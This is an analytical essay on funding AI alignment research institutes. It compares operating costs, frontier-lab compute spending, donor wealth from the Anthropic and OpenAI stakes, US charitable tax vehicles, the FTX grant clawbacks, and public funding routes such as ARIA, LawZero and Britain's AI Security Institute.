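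Another non-profit, FAR.AI, provides a rough check on the table's figure of $0.73 million per person. FAR.AI does alignment research and runs events for the field, and has 40 or more staff according to its job advertisement *Research Scientist*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) gives its funding commitments for 2025, which come to about $0.75 million per person if spent in one year, or half as much per year if spent over two. The table's figure is therefore on the generous side for the field, as one would expect from Resolution's salaries.

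Resolution had nearly 30 staff by August 2026, a couple of months after its launch, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Some of them came through the merger with Timaeus rather than new hiring. Its operations advertisement gives a figure of more than 60 staff within six months.

### What frontier scale costs

Anthropic, a frontier lab, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. At that rate, these uses cost about $12 billion a year, around fifty times the total budget of the 200-person laboratory.

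This estimate is more than the price of one training run because it includes experiments and the tokens that employees use at work. An institution that copied known methods might reach similar capability for less. But the cost of frontier research is rising quickly. The same estimate for the first half of 2025 was $1.2 billion, so a funder who budgeted for frontier research then would have needed five times as much a year later.

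Buyers also have to order data-centre capacity years ahead. Anthropic has agreed to lease chips from Broadcom for about $161 billion over five years, and its contract with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Tom's Hardware puts the named deals at roughly $800 billion in total. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for all the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, most of them for computing.

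Anthropic can get out of only some of these contracts. An annually renewed grant from a donor or parliament would be a poor basis for signing one, because the institution would still owe the money if the next instalment didn't arrive. Anthropic is in a stronger position because it had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has $131 billion on hand.

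### Which funders can sustain which scale

Most private foundations in the United States pay out about 5% of their assets each year, the legal minimum, according to the Associated Press article *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually*. At that rate, supporting an institution indefinitely requires an endowment of twenty times its yearly cost.

| Scale | Cost a year | Endowment at 5% | Who could sustain it |
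|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy institute | $6 million | $120 million | A foundation or one wealthy donor |
| Alignment institute | $44 million | $880 million | A large foundation, a billionaire or a state |
| Laboratory training mid-sized models | $233 million | $4.7 billion | One of the largest foundations, a multi-billionaire or a state |
| Research compute at a frontier lab | About $12 billion | About $240 billion | A large state, or a company with investors and customers |

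The Marguerite Casey Foundation, which funds community groups, had an endowment of around $870 million and plans to give away at least $50 million a year. It could barely fund the alignment institute in the second row, and only if it stopped funding everything else. A foundation that wants a varied portfolio has to be several times larger or share the cost.

A person with exactly $1 billion could endow the alignment institute by giving away almost everything, or run the 200-person laboratory for a little over four years. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares at the listing, and one such sale would fund the alignment institute for more than five years. At frontier scale, even $10 billion would last less than a year. Very few people own $240 billion, and those who do hold most of it in shares that they could not sell quickly without driving down the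 price.

A national government can easily afford the first three rows, though it may choose not to. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany promised LawZero is a little over US$200 million, not quite enough to run the 200-person laboratory for one year. Research compute at frontier scale costs about 150 times the British institute's yearly budget. A large state could pay that from taxes, but it would be a major national programme competing with every other ministry for funds. One estimate for a European public laboratory at frontier scale is €30–35 billion.

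### Absorptive capacity

A field can have more money than it can use. Absorptive capacity is the amount a field or organisation can spend well in a given time. In alignment research, it is limited mainly by the number of people who can lead a project. These people decide which questions are worth asking, notice when a result is wrong and train junior colleagues. Researchers develop this judgement over years, mostly by working closely with someone who already has it.

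Suppose, using invented figures, that fifty people can lead alignment projects and that each can supervise eight researchers. The field then has room for 400 researchers. Ten times as many would need 500 leaders, and reaching that number would take more than twelve years if the number of leaders grew by 20% a year, or about seven years at 40%. The real field also has too few leaders to absorb a sudden increase in funding. If donors multiply their giving by ten next year, much of the extra money will raise salaries, move people between groups or fund projects without experienced supervision.

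Funders are behaving as though leaders are scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder with more good applicants than money would have less reason to advertise for founders. The British-led Alignment Project has spread its money more thinly. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, about £27 million was available for some 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. Small grants can attract researchers from other fields, who may later become leaders, but they do not produce an experienced research director within a year.

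Anthropic's growth from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026 is a reason to doubt that the limit is so strict. However, Anthropic could hire engineers, salespeople and managers with ordinary industry experience and pay them in shares that were rising fast. An institute that needs people who can judge a new idea in alignment theory has far fewer to choose from. Resolution's philosophy programme does widen the pool, since it is open to philosophers who have never worked on AI.

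Automated research might loosen the limit by letting each leader direct AI models as well as people. Resolution's launch post gives two reasons to think this has become possible: AI coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025, so they can now run experiments, and models have begun to make progress in mathematical research, including settling a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. An institution that cannot hire experienced staff could then spend the money on tokens instead.

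How much this helps depends on the share of the work that still needs an experienced person. If that share is *h*, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, then the leader's output rises by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

This is Amdahl's law from computer science. If a quarter of the work needs the leader's judgement and AI does the rest ten times faster, output roughly triples. With infinitely fast AI, it would only quadruple. To get ten times the research from the same leaders, *h* has to fall below a tenth, so models must take over much of the judgement as well as the labour.

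Resolution's founders accept that models do not yet match the best human researchers in this judgement. They say that choosing which theorem to prove, or even finding the right definition, may be harder than the proof. They plan to check automated work with both theory and experiments, so that fewer false results get through. They also admit that some mistakes will be very hard to catch, and they are not confident automation will work in time. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a researcher joining to work on the basic theory of agents hopes to speed up the team's research with AI but is unsure how much it will help.

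Frontier labs offer some evidence, though it concerns software more than research. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This does not mean progress was 45 times as fast, since code is easy to produce in bulk and the company kept hiring throughout. Alignment theory may be harder to speed up than software, because faults in a program usually become apparent sooner than faults in a definition.

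If automation does work, the budget would be much larger and most of it would go to compute. Resolution's founders are preparing to raise at least $1 billion, ten times their initial target. With 80 staff and another assumed period of three years, the formula leaves nearly $300 million a year, almost 90% of the total, for the companies that sell tokens and computing power. A funder would need good evidence before paying for that. The most useful evidence would be that each experienced researcher produces more sound results as spending on tokens rises.

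## Raising money from wealthy donors

AI has given a few donors far more wealth than any research institute in this field could need. But most of that wealth is still in shares, and the donors have paid out much less than they have pledged. Anyone raising money for a new institute needs to know how soon each pledge is likely to be paid and who will decide where the money goes.

### Who can pay now

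Coefficient Giving has been funding this field longer than the other large donors. It has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to The Next Web, and a later count in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đợt IPO kỷ lục của Anthropic làm dấy lên kỳ vọng* puts the total above $8 billion. It expects to give about $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The other $1 billion has to cover AI, animal welfare and Coefficient's other programmes. Coefficient describes the increase for global health as a one-off, so in 2027 it might have more money for AI or might just give less overall.

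The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has far more wealth but much less experience giving it away. It owns 26% of the company, a stake Observer values at around $130 billion. In 2024 it granted $7.6 million, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" without saying when it would give the money, and in March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year.

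The $130 billion figure is also out of date. It implies that the company is worth $500 billion, but OpenAI reported a value of $852 billion in March, according to Ruwitch (2026). A 26% stake would then be worth about $220 billion, minus whatever the foundation lost when OpenAI issued shares to new investors. At either valuation, $1 billion is less than 1% of the stake.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half the employees take part in the company's matching scheme for donated shares. In October 2026 Anthropic added a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares. Together these commitments come to roughly 20% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

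| Source | Wealth on paper | Money moving |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | About $2 billion in 2026, half for global health |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, about $130 billion at an old price | $7.6 million in 2024, at least $1 billion promised in March 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion pledged, at the listing price | At least one founder planned a gift for late 2026 |
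| Anthropic's employees, with the company match | No published total | A $2 billion match for donations made in August 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $70 billion at the listing price | Rules for giving still to come |

Coefficient is the easiest of these for a new institute to approach because it publishes calls for proposals and employs people who can assess technical work. The Anthropic fund may never be a likely source. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company's AI safety research will mostly stay in-house because it also has commercial value. It suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or give money directly to particular groups, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. An outside alignment institute could qualify as a non-profit, but the company has not said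 it wants to fund one.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares cost $83 in the offering and closed their first day at just over $97. By the fourth day they had closed below $83. They then rose four days in a row, reaching $110.76 on 1 December, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026).

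OpenAI has not listed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports the company has also lowered the valuation it wants from new investors, from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because they showed less interest than it expected. Until OpenAI lists, the foundation can sell shares only in private deals, so it may struggle to pay for a large grant programme in cash.

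A listing makes shares easier to sell and gives them a public price. Before Anthropic was listed, journalists had to estimate the value of its 5% pledge. On 19 October, Olson (2026) wrote in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the pledge would amount to $100 billion. Six days later, Pillai (2026) gave a figure of $48 billion in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*.

Both did the arithmetic correctly. Pillai took 5% of $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in its last private funding round. Olson took 5% of $2 trillion, a valuation the company might reach when it listed. The fund actually holds 846,840,960 shares, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's prospectus. The later values in this table are that number multiplied by the share price.

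| Basis | Company value or share price | Value of the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round, May 2026 | $965 billion | $48 billion |
| Offering price, November | $83 a share | $70 billion |
| First day's close | $97 a share | $82 billion |
| Close on 1 December | $110.76 a share | $94 billion |
| Valuation hoped for in October | $2 trillion | $100 billion |

So the fund gained about $24 billion on paper within two weeks of the offering, though its shares also traded below the offering price during that time. The fund could not raise these amounts by selling everything, because a sale of that size would push the price down.

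The fund's percentage can also grow. Anthropic's board may, but doesn't have to, add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The first milestone is $124.50 (1.5 × $83). The price has to close above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so the earliest possible addition is in spring 2027.

### How shares become a grant

The money passes through several stages before a research institute can spend it, and it can stop at any of them.

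1. The donor makes a pledge. This may have no legal force, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, applies those two words to the giving promised at Anthropic. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL's reporter that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".
2. The donor sells shares and gives the cash, or transfers the shares themselves. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.
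3. A legal vehicle, such as a foundation, receives the gift. The donor may get a tax deduction at this point, although no working charity has received anything yet.
4. Someone chooses a recipient. At a staffed foundation, specialists read the proposal and recommend a grant. A donor without staff has to find advisers or decide alone.
5. The vehicle sells enough shares to raise the cash and pays the institute, often in instalments.

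Anthropic's employees had reached the third stage by October 2026. They gave shares to charity in August, and the company recorded a $2 billion expense for matching them, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. In October the company matched the gifts with about 28 million non-voting shares. Staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later get a one-to-one match, while early employees could get three-to-one. An early employee's gift of $1 million could therefore put $4 million into charitable vehicles.

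Those gifts are much more certain than the founders' pledge because the employees have already given away their shares. But the money may take years to reach researchers. Some of Anthropic's staff give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. The charity owns the money, so the donor can't take it back, but the donor can leave it there indefinitely.

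The Public Benefit Fund is at an earlier stage, although Anthropic has already transferred shares to it. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Until the board approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out, and the prospectus allows the shares to be sold as well as donated. In that sense, Anthropic has moved the shares from one part of itself to another. The announcement made the commitment subject to a shareholder vote, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the prospectus eight days later.

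### What US tax law rewards and requires

American donors have a strong tax reason to give shares directly to a charity instead of selling them and giving the cash. Suppose a Californian employee holds $100 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. If she sells them, she owes federal tax of 23.8% and state tax of up to 13.3% on the gain. At the top rates this leaves her $62.9 million, before counting any deduction for a later gift. If she gives the shares to a charity, the charity can sell them and keep nearly all of the $100 million.

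She can also deduct the gift from her taxable income, up to a limit. For shares held for more than a year, the limit is usually 30% of the year's income if the gift goes to a public charity or a donor-advised fund, and 20% if it goes to a private foundation. She can carry any unused deduction forward for five years. If an Anthropic founder's only income for the year came from selling the $250 million of shares he planned to sell at the listing, he could deduct about $75 million of gifts to public charities. The deduction gives him little reason to give billions at once, though he would still avoid tax on the gain.

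The choice of vehicle matters even more to a research institute, because it determines whether the money has to come out again.

| Vehicle | Deduction when shares go in | Minimum payout | Limit on holding one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Market value if the shares are listed, usually what the donor paid if not | About 5% of assets a year | Usually 20% of voting shares, counting those of the donor and family |
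| Donor-advised fund | Market value | None | The same 20% |
| Public charity | Market value | None | None in most cases |
| Donor's own LLC | None until the LLC gives to a charity | None | None |

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. If it pays out less than the required minimum and does not correct this in time, it owes a 30% tax on the shortfall. There is also a limit on the company shares it can hold, which prevents a family from using a charity to keep control of a business. If a gift takes the foundation over that limit, it generally has five years to sell the excess.

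Listing helps donors who prefer a private foundation. Before November, Anthropic founders who gave shares to one could normally deduct only what they had paid for them, which was probably close to nothing. Now they can deduct the shares' market value. The 20% limit on a foundation's holdings in one company would rarely affect them, since foundations with no more than 2% of a company are exempt. If the seven founders hold equal amounts, the $112 billion pledge implies that each has about $20 billion of shares, or 1.3% of the company.

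Neither the payout rule nor the limit on holdings has applied to OpenAI's non-profit, which has filed its tax returns as a public charity. If it were a private foundation, it would have to sell part of its 26% stake or qualify for an exemption. It would also have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year on assets of $130 billion, more than six times what it promised in March.

LLCs give donors the most freedom. An LLC can invest in companies, support political causes and keep its spending private. Anthropic says it chose an LLC so it could switch between different kinds of giving, and it has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. An LLC also doesn't have to spend anything, so applicants may wait longer for a decision than they would with a private foundation, which has to spend its required 5% every year.

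Donor-advised funds and foundations much prefer to give to registered charities, and a new institute can take months to register. Founders who need money sooner often use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that charges a fee to receive grants on the new project's behalf.

### The $37 billion projection

Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year in new giving rests largely on an essay from May 2026 by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She added up the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, and got roughly $370 billion. She then assumed that the owners would pay out 10% a year:

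$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year.

If share prices halved, the assets would be worth $185 billion and the same 10% payout would give $18.5 billion a year. Ransohoff also said that the yearly figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger share. Doubled valuations would give $74 billion at a 10% payout, so reaching $100 billion would take a payout of about 13.5%.

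The payout rate is the weaker assumption. Share prices have risen since May, and Ransohoff wrote before Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund. But a 10% payout is twice what the law requires of a private foundation. It is also about thirteen times what the OpenAI Foundation promised in March, as a share of its $130 billion stake.

| Share of assets paid out each year | Share prices halve ($185 billion) | As projected ($370 billion) | Share prices double ($740 billion) |
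|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, the OpenAI Foundation's promise for its first year | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 5%, the legal minimum for a private foundation | $9.3 billion | $18.5 billion | $37 billion |
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $18.5 billion | $37 billion | $74 billion |

Paying out 10% also uses up the assets unless they grow. If share prices stayed flat and donors gave away a tenth of what remained each year, half would be gone in under seven years. This might suit a donor who expects transformative AI within that time, but it would not suit one who wants to leave a permanent foundation.

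The projection covers giving to all causes. An alignment institute costing $44 million a year would need about 0.12% of $37 billion, or 1.5% of the $2.8 billion in the top row. Even under the most pessimistic combination in the table, donors could fund several such institutes if they chose to, so an institute's founders should worry less about the total than about reaching the people who decide where it goes.

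### When the money has to go back

The FTX Future Fund damaged confidence in donors' large promises more than any fall in share prices has. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the fund in February 2022, with AI risk among its main concerns. They planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September they had committed about $160 million. The fund also gave more than a hundred outside people budgets from which to recommend grants, so it moved much faster than a foundation with such a small staff normally could.

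In November customers tried to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because it had secretly diverted their money. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some researchers had already left jobs or hired people because they were counting on those grants.

Others had received their money and then had to consider returning it. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover gifts made in the two years before filing, if the company was insolvent at the time or meant to cheat its creditors. State law often allows them to recover older gifts. A supplier that sold the company something in good faith can usually keep its payment, but a charity gave nothing of equal value in return, and having spent the money on salaries is no defence.

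Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruism organisations, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and related bodies in 2022. The Alignment Research Center decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's new managers went to court for information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, another research non-profit.

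FTX's collapse is a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic's share price fell. Anthropic is a listed company with published accounts, and a charity that sold donated shares at $100 would keep the money if the price later dropped to $50. A fall would more likely harm grants that a donor has promised but not yet paid. An institute can protect itself against that by hiring only as cash arrives. To withstand a collapse like FTX's, it would need a reserve or several donors whose fortunes come from different businesses, and most new institutes have neither.

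### When the founder dies

The Allen Institute for AI continued after Paul Allen died in October 2018. His sister Jody Allen took charge of his estate, which kept funding the institute. The institute later released open language models, which anyone can download and study, and was still releasing them in 2026.

The Allen Institute for AI's sources of money have changed. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and the chipmaker Nvidia together committed $152 million over five years for open models to support scientific research. In the same year, the estate of Paul Allen, the institute's founder, set up a separate foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, with about $3.1 billion. The fund supports work on biology and the environment as well as AI, so the institute has to share attention with causes that Allen might have weighed differently.

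Allen's fortune shows how slowly an estate can turn into charitable money. He wanted most of it to go to philanthropy eventually, but seven years after his death the estate still owned two sports teams, the Seattle Seahawks and the Portland Trail Blazers. An institute whose founder died without leaving it an endowment could easily run out of cash before the executors finished selling the estate's assets.

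The Allen Institute was lucky in its founder's heirs and in the size of his fortune. It also had four years to build a reputation while he was alive, which must have made it easier to attract a government agency and a chipmaker later. A new institute that relies on one person should ask early for money that person cannot take back. A promise in a will is much weaker, since people change their wills.

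### Donors who cannot judge the science

A person who made a fortune in software may be no better than anyone else at judging a proof about how neural networks learn, so applicants who are good at raising money but mediocre at research can win funding. Track records help less than usual, because the field is young and few results have had time to prove useful.

Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Most donors respond by paying someone else to judge research for them. This works only if the donor can recognise a good adviser, which is easier than judging the research but still difficult. Delegation also concentrates decisions, so if many donors ask the same few advisers, a research approach that those advisers dislike may get nothing from any of those donors.

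Giving more to a group with a good reputation is simpler, but a group with more money than it can use may pass the rest on to others. The donor has then chosen a grantmaker without checking whether it is good at making grants.

A donor can learn something about a proposal's merit without understanding the mathematics. She can pay two experts who disagree about the approach to read the proposal separately. She can ask the applicants which result would make them abandon the project, and be suspicious if they can't name one. She can also start with a one-year grant and see whether researchers outside the group use the work.

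### Other causes and political attack

Alignment research competes with causes that are much easier to explain. Health and jobs feature prominently in the OpenAI Foundation's plans, and it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to run its life sciences work. Its "AI resilience" programme does cover model safety, along with the safety of young users and preparation for biological threats. In 2024 the foundation gave $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research, together about a quarter of a very small total for the year.

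Charities for global health and animal welfare are also courting Anthropic's employees. The philosopher Peter Singer calls the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, is building a supply of mobile phones so it can reach more people if donations rise. A donor choosing between GiveDirectly and an alignment institute has to weigh near-certain help for families now against research that may fail completely. Many thoughtful people would choose the families, so an institute's founders need to explain why a donor should fund the research instead. Their best argument is probably that few other donors will, though this may soon stop being true as AI fortunes grow.

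Companies may have a further reason to prefer visible causes. Pillai calls AI philanthropy "a form of reputation management", a way to soften the anger that job losses and data centres will cause. He offers no evidence about what anyone at Anthropic was thinking. But if he is even partly right, giving money to displaced workers will help the company's reputation more than funding a paper on learning theory.

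Effective altruism, the movement that did most to get donors interested in AI risk, has become a political target. It encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to find where their help does most good, and Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties to it. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticized the movement. After Anthropic announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death".

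People who choose between health programmes have to make such comparisons, but the comparisons look terrible out of context. Sixteen years later, an opponent could use the remark against a fund that had not yet announced any grants. Berger, whose organisation grew out of the same circles, says the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defends its aim.

A new research institute that hopes to advise ministers or test models alongside a government agency may find officials reluctant to work with it if its donors are close to effective altruism. Refusing their money would avoid this problem but make the institute harder to fund, since these donors were willing to support this research when hardly anyone else was. Founders can also look for other backers and describe their work in terms that do not depend on the movement's ideas. For example, proving that a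 training method is safe is useful even to people who dislike effective altruism or have never heard of it.

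## Raising money from a government

A government can keep paying researchers when share prices fall and after any one donor has died. But founders who want public money have to convince ministers, finance officials and often a parliament, and then work under rules that the state wrote for other activities. How burdensome those rules are depends on which part of the state pays.

### Four routes to public money

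A government can set up an institute inside a ministry, pay for research through a specialised agency such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), give a grant to an outside non-profit, or supply computing power.

| Route | Who decides | How fast | Pay | Buying rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute inside a ministry | Ministers and the finance ministry | About six months for Britain's institute | Civil service grades, sometimes with allowances | Public procurement law |
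| Research agency | A programme director, within the agency's budget | Nearly three years to create ARIA, much less for each grant | Agency and grantees set their own | ARIA is exempt from procurement law |
| Grant to an outside non-profit | Ministers and officials of every government that pays | Seven months for LawZero, counting from the letter of intent | The non-profit sets its own | Whatever the grant agreement requires |
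| Publicly owned compute | Officials or expert panels who allot time on the machines | Years to build, much less to apply | Covers no salaries | The state buys the hardware |

An institute inside a ministry can start quickly if someone powerful supports it. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million and the backing of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute. Such a body can also brief ministers directly and work with the intelligence agencies. But it normally has to advertise large contracts and compare bids before buying. These rules protect taxpayers from favouritism, but they can delay a team that needs chips quickly.

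ARIA is Britain's version of DARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. It hires scientists as programme directors for a few years and lets each choose a problem and the people to work on it, with much less committee review than at a research council. One director, David Dalrymple, designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to find mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. Yoshua Bengio became its scientific director in 2024, the year before he launched LawZero. In 2025 the programme invited bids for £18 million to run a single research organisation, though ARIA appears to have dropped that plan later.

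Parliament gave ARIA unusual freedom in the 2022 law that created it. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, it can buy equipment without following the usual procurement rules, and ministers cannot dissolve it for ten years. These freedoms took time to arrange, and ARIA started work in January 2023, nearly three years after the government promised the money in March 2020.

Applying to ARIA is a bit like applying to a private foundation, because one well-informed person can champion the idea. It has a similar weakness, since the next programme director may care about something else.

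Public compute is most useful to an institute that has already found money for salaries. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, has more than 5,000 GPUs, but many research groups share them. Canada is spending C$2 billion on AI computing over five years, including C$300 million for a fund that helps users pay for computing time, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025*. Only for-profit companies registered in Canada can apply to the fund, so LawZero, a non-profit, was ineligible. Bennett Jones put the maximum grant at C$5 million over up to three years, which is less than 2% of what Canada and Germany later offered LawZero.

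### How LawZero got its money

Donors gave LawZero about $30 million, which was meant to last about 18 months from its launch in June 2025. The Gates Foundation's grant, announced that August, was for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) presented the research as useful for drug discovery as well as safety, which may have appealed to a foundation known mainly for global health. At the planned rate of spending, the $35 million raised by then would have lasted until about March 2027, or run out sooner if the team grew.

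Canada and Germany were meanwhile building a partnership covering much more than LawZero. In December 2025 their digital ministers, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, met in Montréal and agreed to start a Digital Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). On 14 February 2026 they signed a declaration on AI alongside the Munich Security Conference.

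Solomon was visiting Germany, Saudi Arabia and India to seek investment. When a reporter asked whether Canada would lead on governing AI, he pointed to Bengio's work and said people around the world were very interested in it, according to CFJC Today's *AI minister seeks new investments through visits to Germany, Saudi Arabia, India*. LawZero gave him something concrete to show other governments.

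Five days after the Munich declaration, Solomon said in New Delhi that Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Such a letter records that the parties mean to make a deal, but it doesn't normally oblige anyone to pay. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Canada or in total. It aimed to have more than 200 staff, up from 15 at its launch.

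The two governments announced the money in Montréal on 16 September 2026. Canada's share is up to C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* converts the German share to more than C$160 million, which makes the total at least C$310 million rather than the headline figure of C$300 million. The governments may have rounded down. LawZero will have many of its costs in Canadian dollars, so if Germany pays in euros, a 10% fall in the euro would cost LawZero about C$16 million.

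### What "up to" means

"Up to C$300 million" is a maximum. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" the whole sum, but Journal du Canada's *Le Canada accélère sur l'intelligence artificielle avec de nouveaux investissements* (2026) more cautiously described both contributions as planned.

Canadian rules distinguish a grant from a contribution. The recipient of a grant has to qualify for it but generally doesn't have to account for how it spends the money. With a contribution, the government can audit the recipient and pay only for costs the agreement allows, up to a maximum. If LawZero has a contribution agreement and hires more slowly than planned, it could receive much less than C$150 million from Canada even though both sides kept to the agreement.

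LawZero announced no payment schedule, milestones or end date. Its plans for a Berlin office and for computing infrastructure in Canada closely match what the ministers wanted, so they were probably part of the deal, whether or not a contract requires them. LawZero didn't say how many chips it would have or whether it would own them. Since it expects to spend most of its money on compute, much of the Canadian contribution could go to its Canadian suppliers, Hypertec and 5C.

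How long the money has to last matters as much as the total. If LawZero received the maximum, reached 200 staff immediately and spread the money over five years, it would have C$300,000 per person a year for salaries, computing and everything else. The budget above for a laboratory that trains mid-sized models has more than five times as much per person. LawZero would need to find other money, stay smaller or finish sooner.

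### Seven months against six weeks

LawZero waited thirty weeks between the report of its letter of intent and the September announcement, while Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation. The true gap is wider, because LawZero must have been talking to officials before the letter. LawZero also ended up with a maximum instead of a fixed base sum.

The delay would have been dangerous for an institution without other funds. LawZero's initial donations were due to run out about three months after the announcement. Because philanthropists had already paid for a staff and a research plan, LawZero could wait and had something to show ministers. LawZero (2026) calls this early money "catalytic funding". Founders who hope for a large public grant should probably first raise enough private money to last at least two years.

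Canada also promised more money to a company than to a non-profit. Six weeks after the LawZero announcement, it promised to buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Private investors including Nvidia and Bell were also taking part. The C$1.6 billion is more than ten times the most Canada offered LawZero, and about thirty times the C$50 million its own AI Safety Institute received in the national AI strategy.

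A finance ministry can more easily defend buying shares because it may later sell them. The comparison still gives some idea of Canada's priorities. When asked whether AI poses an existential risk, Solomon avoided a direct answer and said only that "we take all the risks seriously", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). On the same panel, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called numerical estimates of extinction risk extremely misleading. LawZero still got its money. A founder doesn't have to persuade a minister that AI might kill everyone if the project also serves an aim the minister already has.

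### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute shows how much a ministry can do when it makes exceptions to its own rules. The institute's budget was around £66 million a year in 2025, and the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 would add £40 million a year if spread over three years.

The institute attracted experienced people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly because it could pay more than the normal civil service scale. In 2025 it advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000. The top figure combined an ordinary salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The institute also offered researchers things a company could not, such as influence on policy and the chance to test models from several competing labs.

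Even so, £145,000 is about $190,000, which is less than Resolution's lowest salary in Berkeley and about a fifth of its highest. A good civil service pension narrows the gap a little.

The institute has also funded outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to about £27 million as OpenAI, Microsoft and other partners joined. The Canadian government contributed C$1 million through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. This is only about 2% of the fund, but it gave Canadian researchers access to a programme that Canada would have struggled to run itself, since few governments employ anyone who can judge a proposal in alignment theory.

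Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, and several of his alignment colleagues then left to create Resolution. Higher pay may not have been their main reason, since they also wanted to work at a larger scale. Either way, the institute had spent public money building a team, and a private donor ended up paying some of its members.

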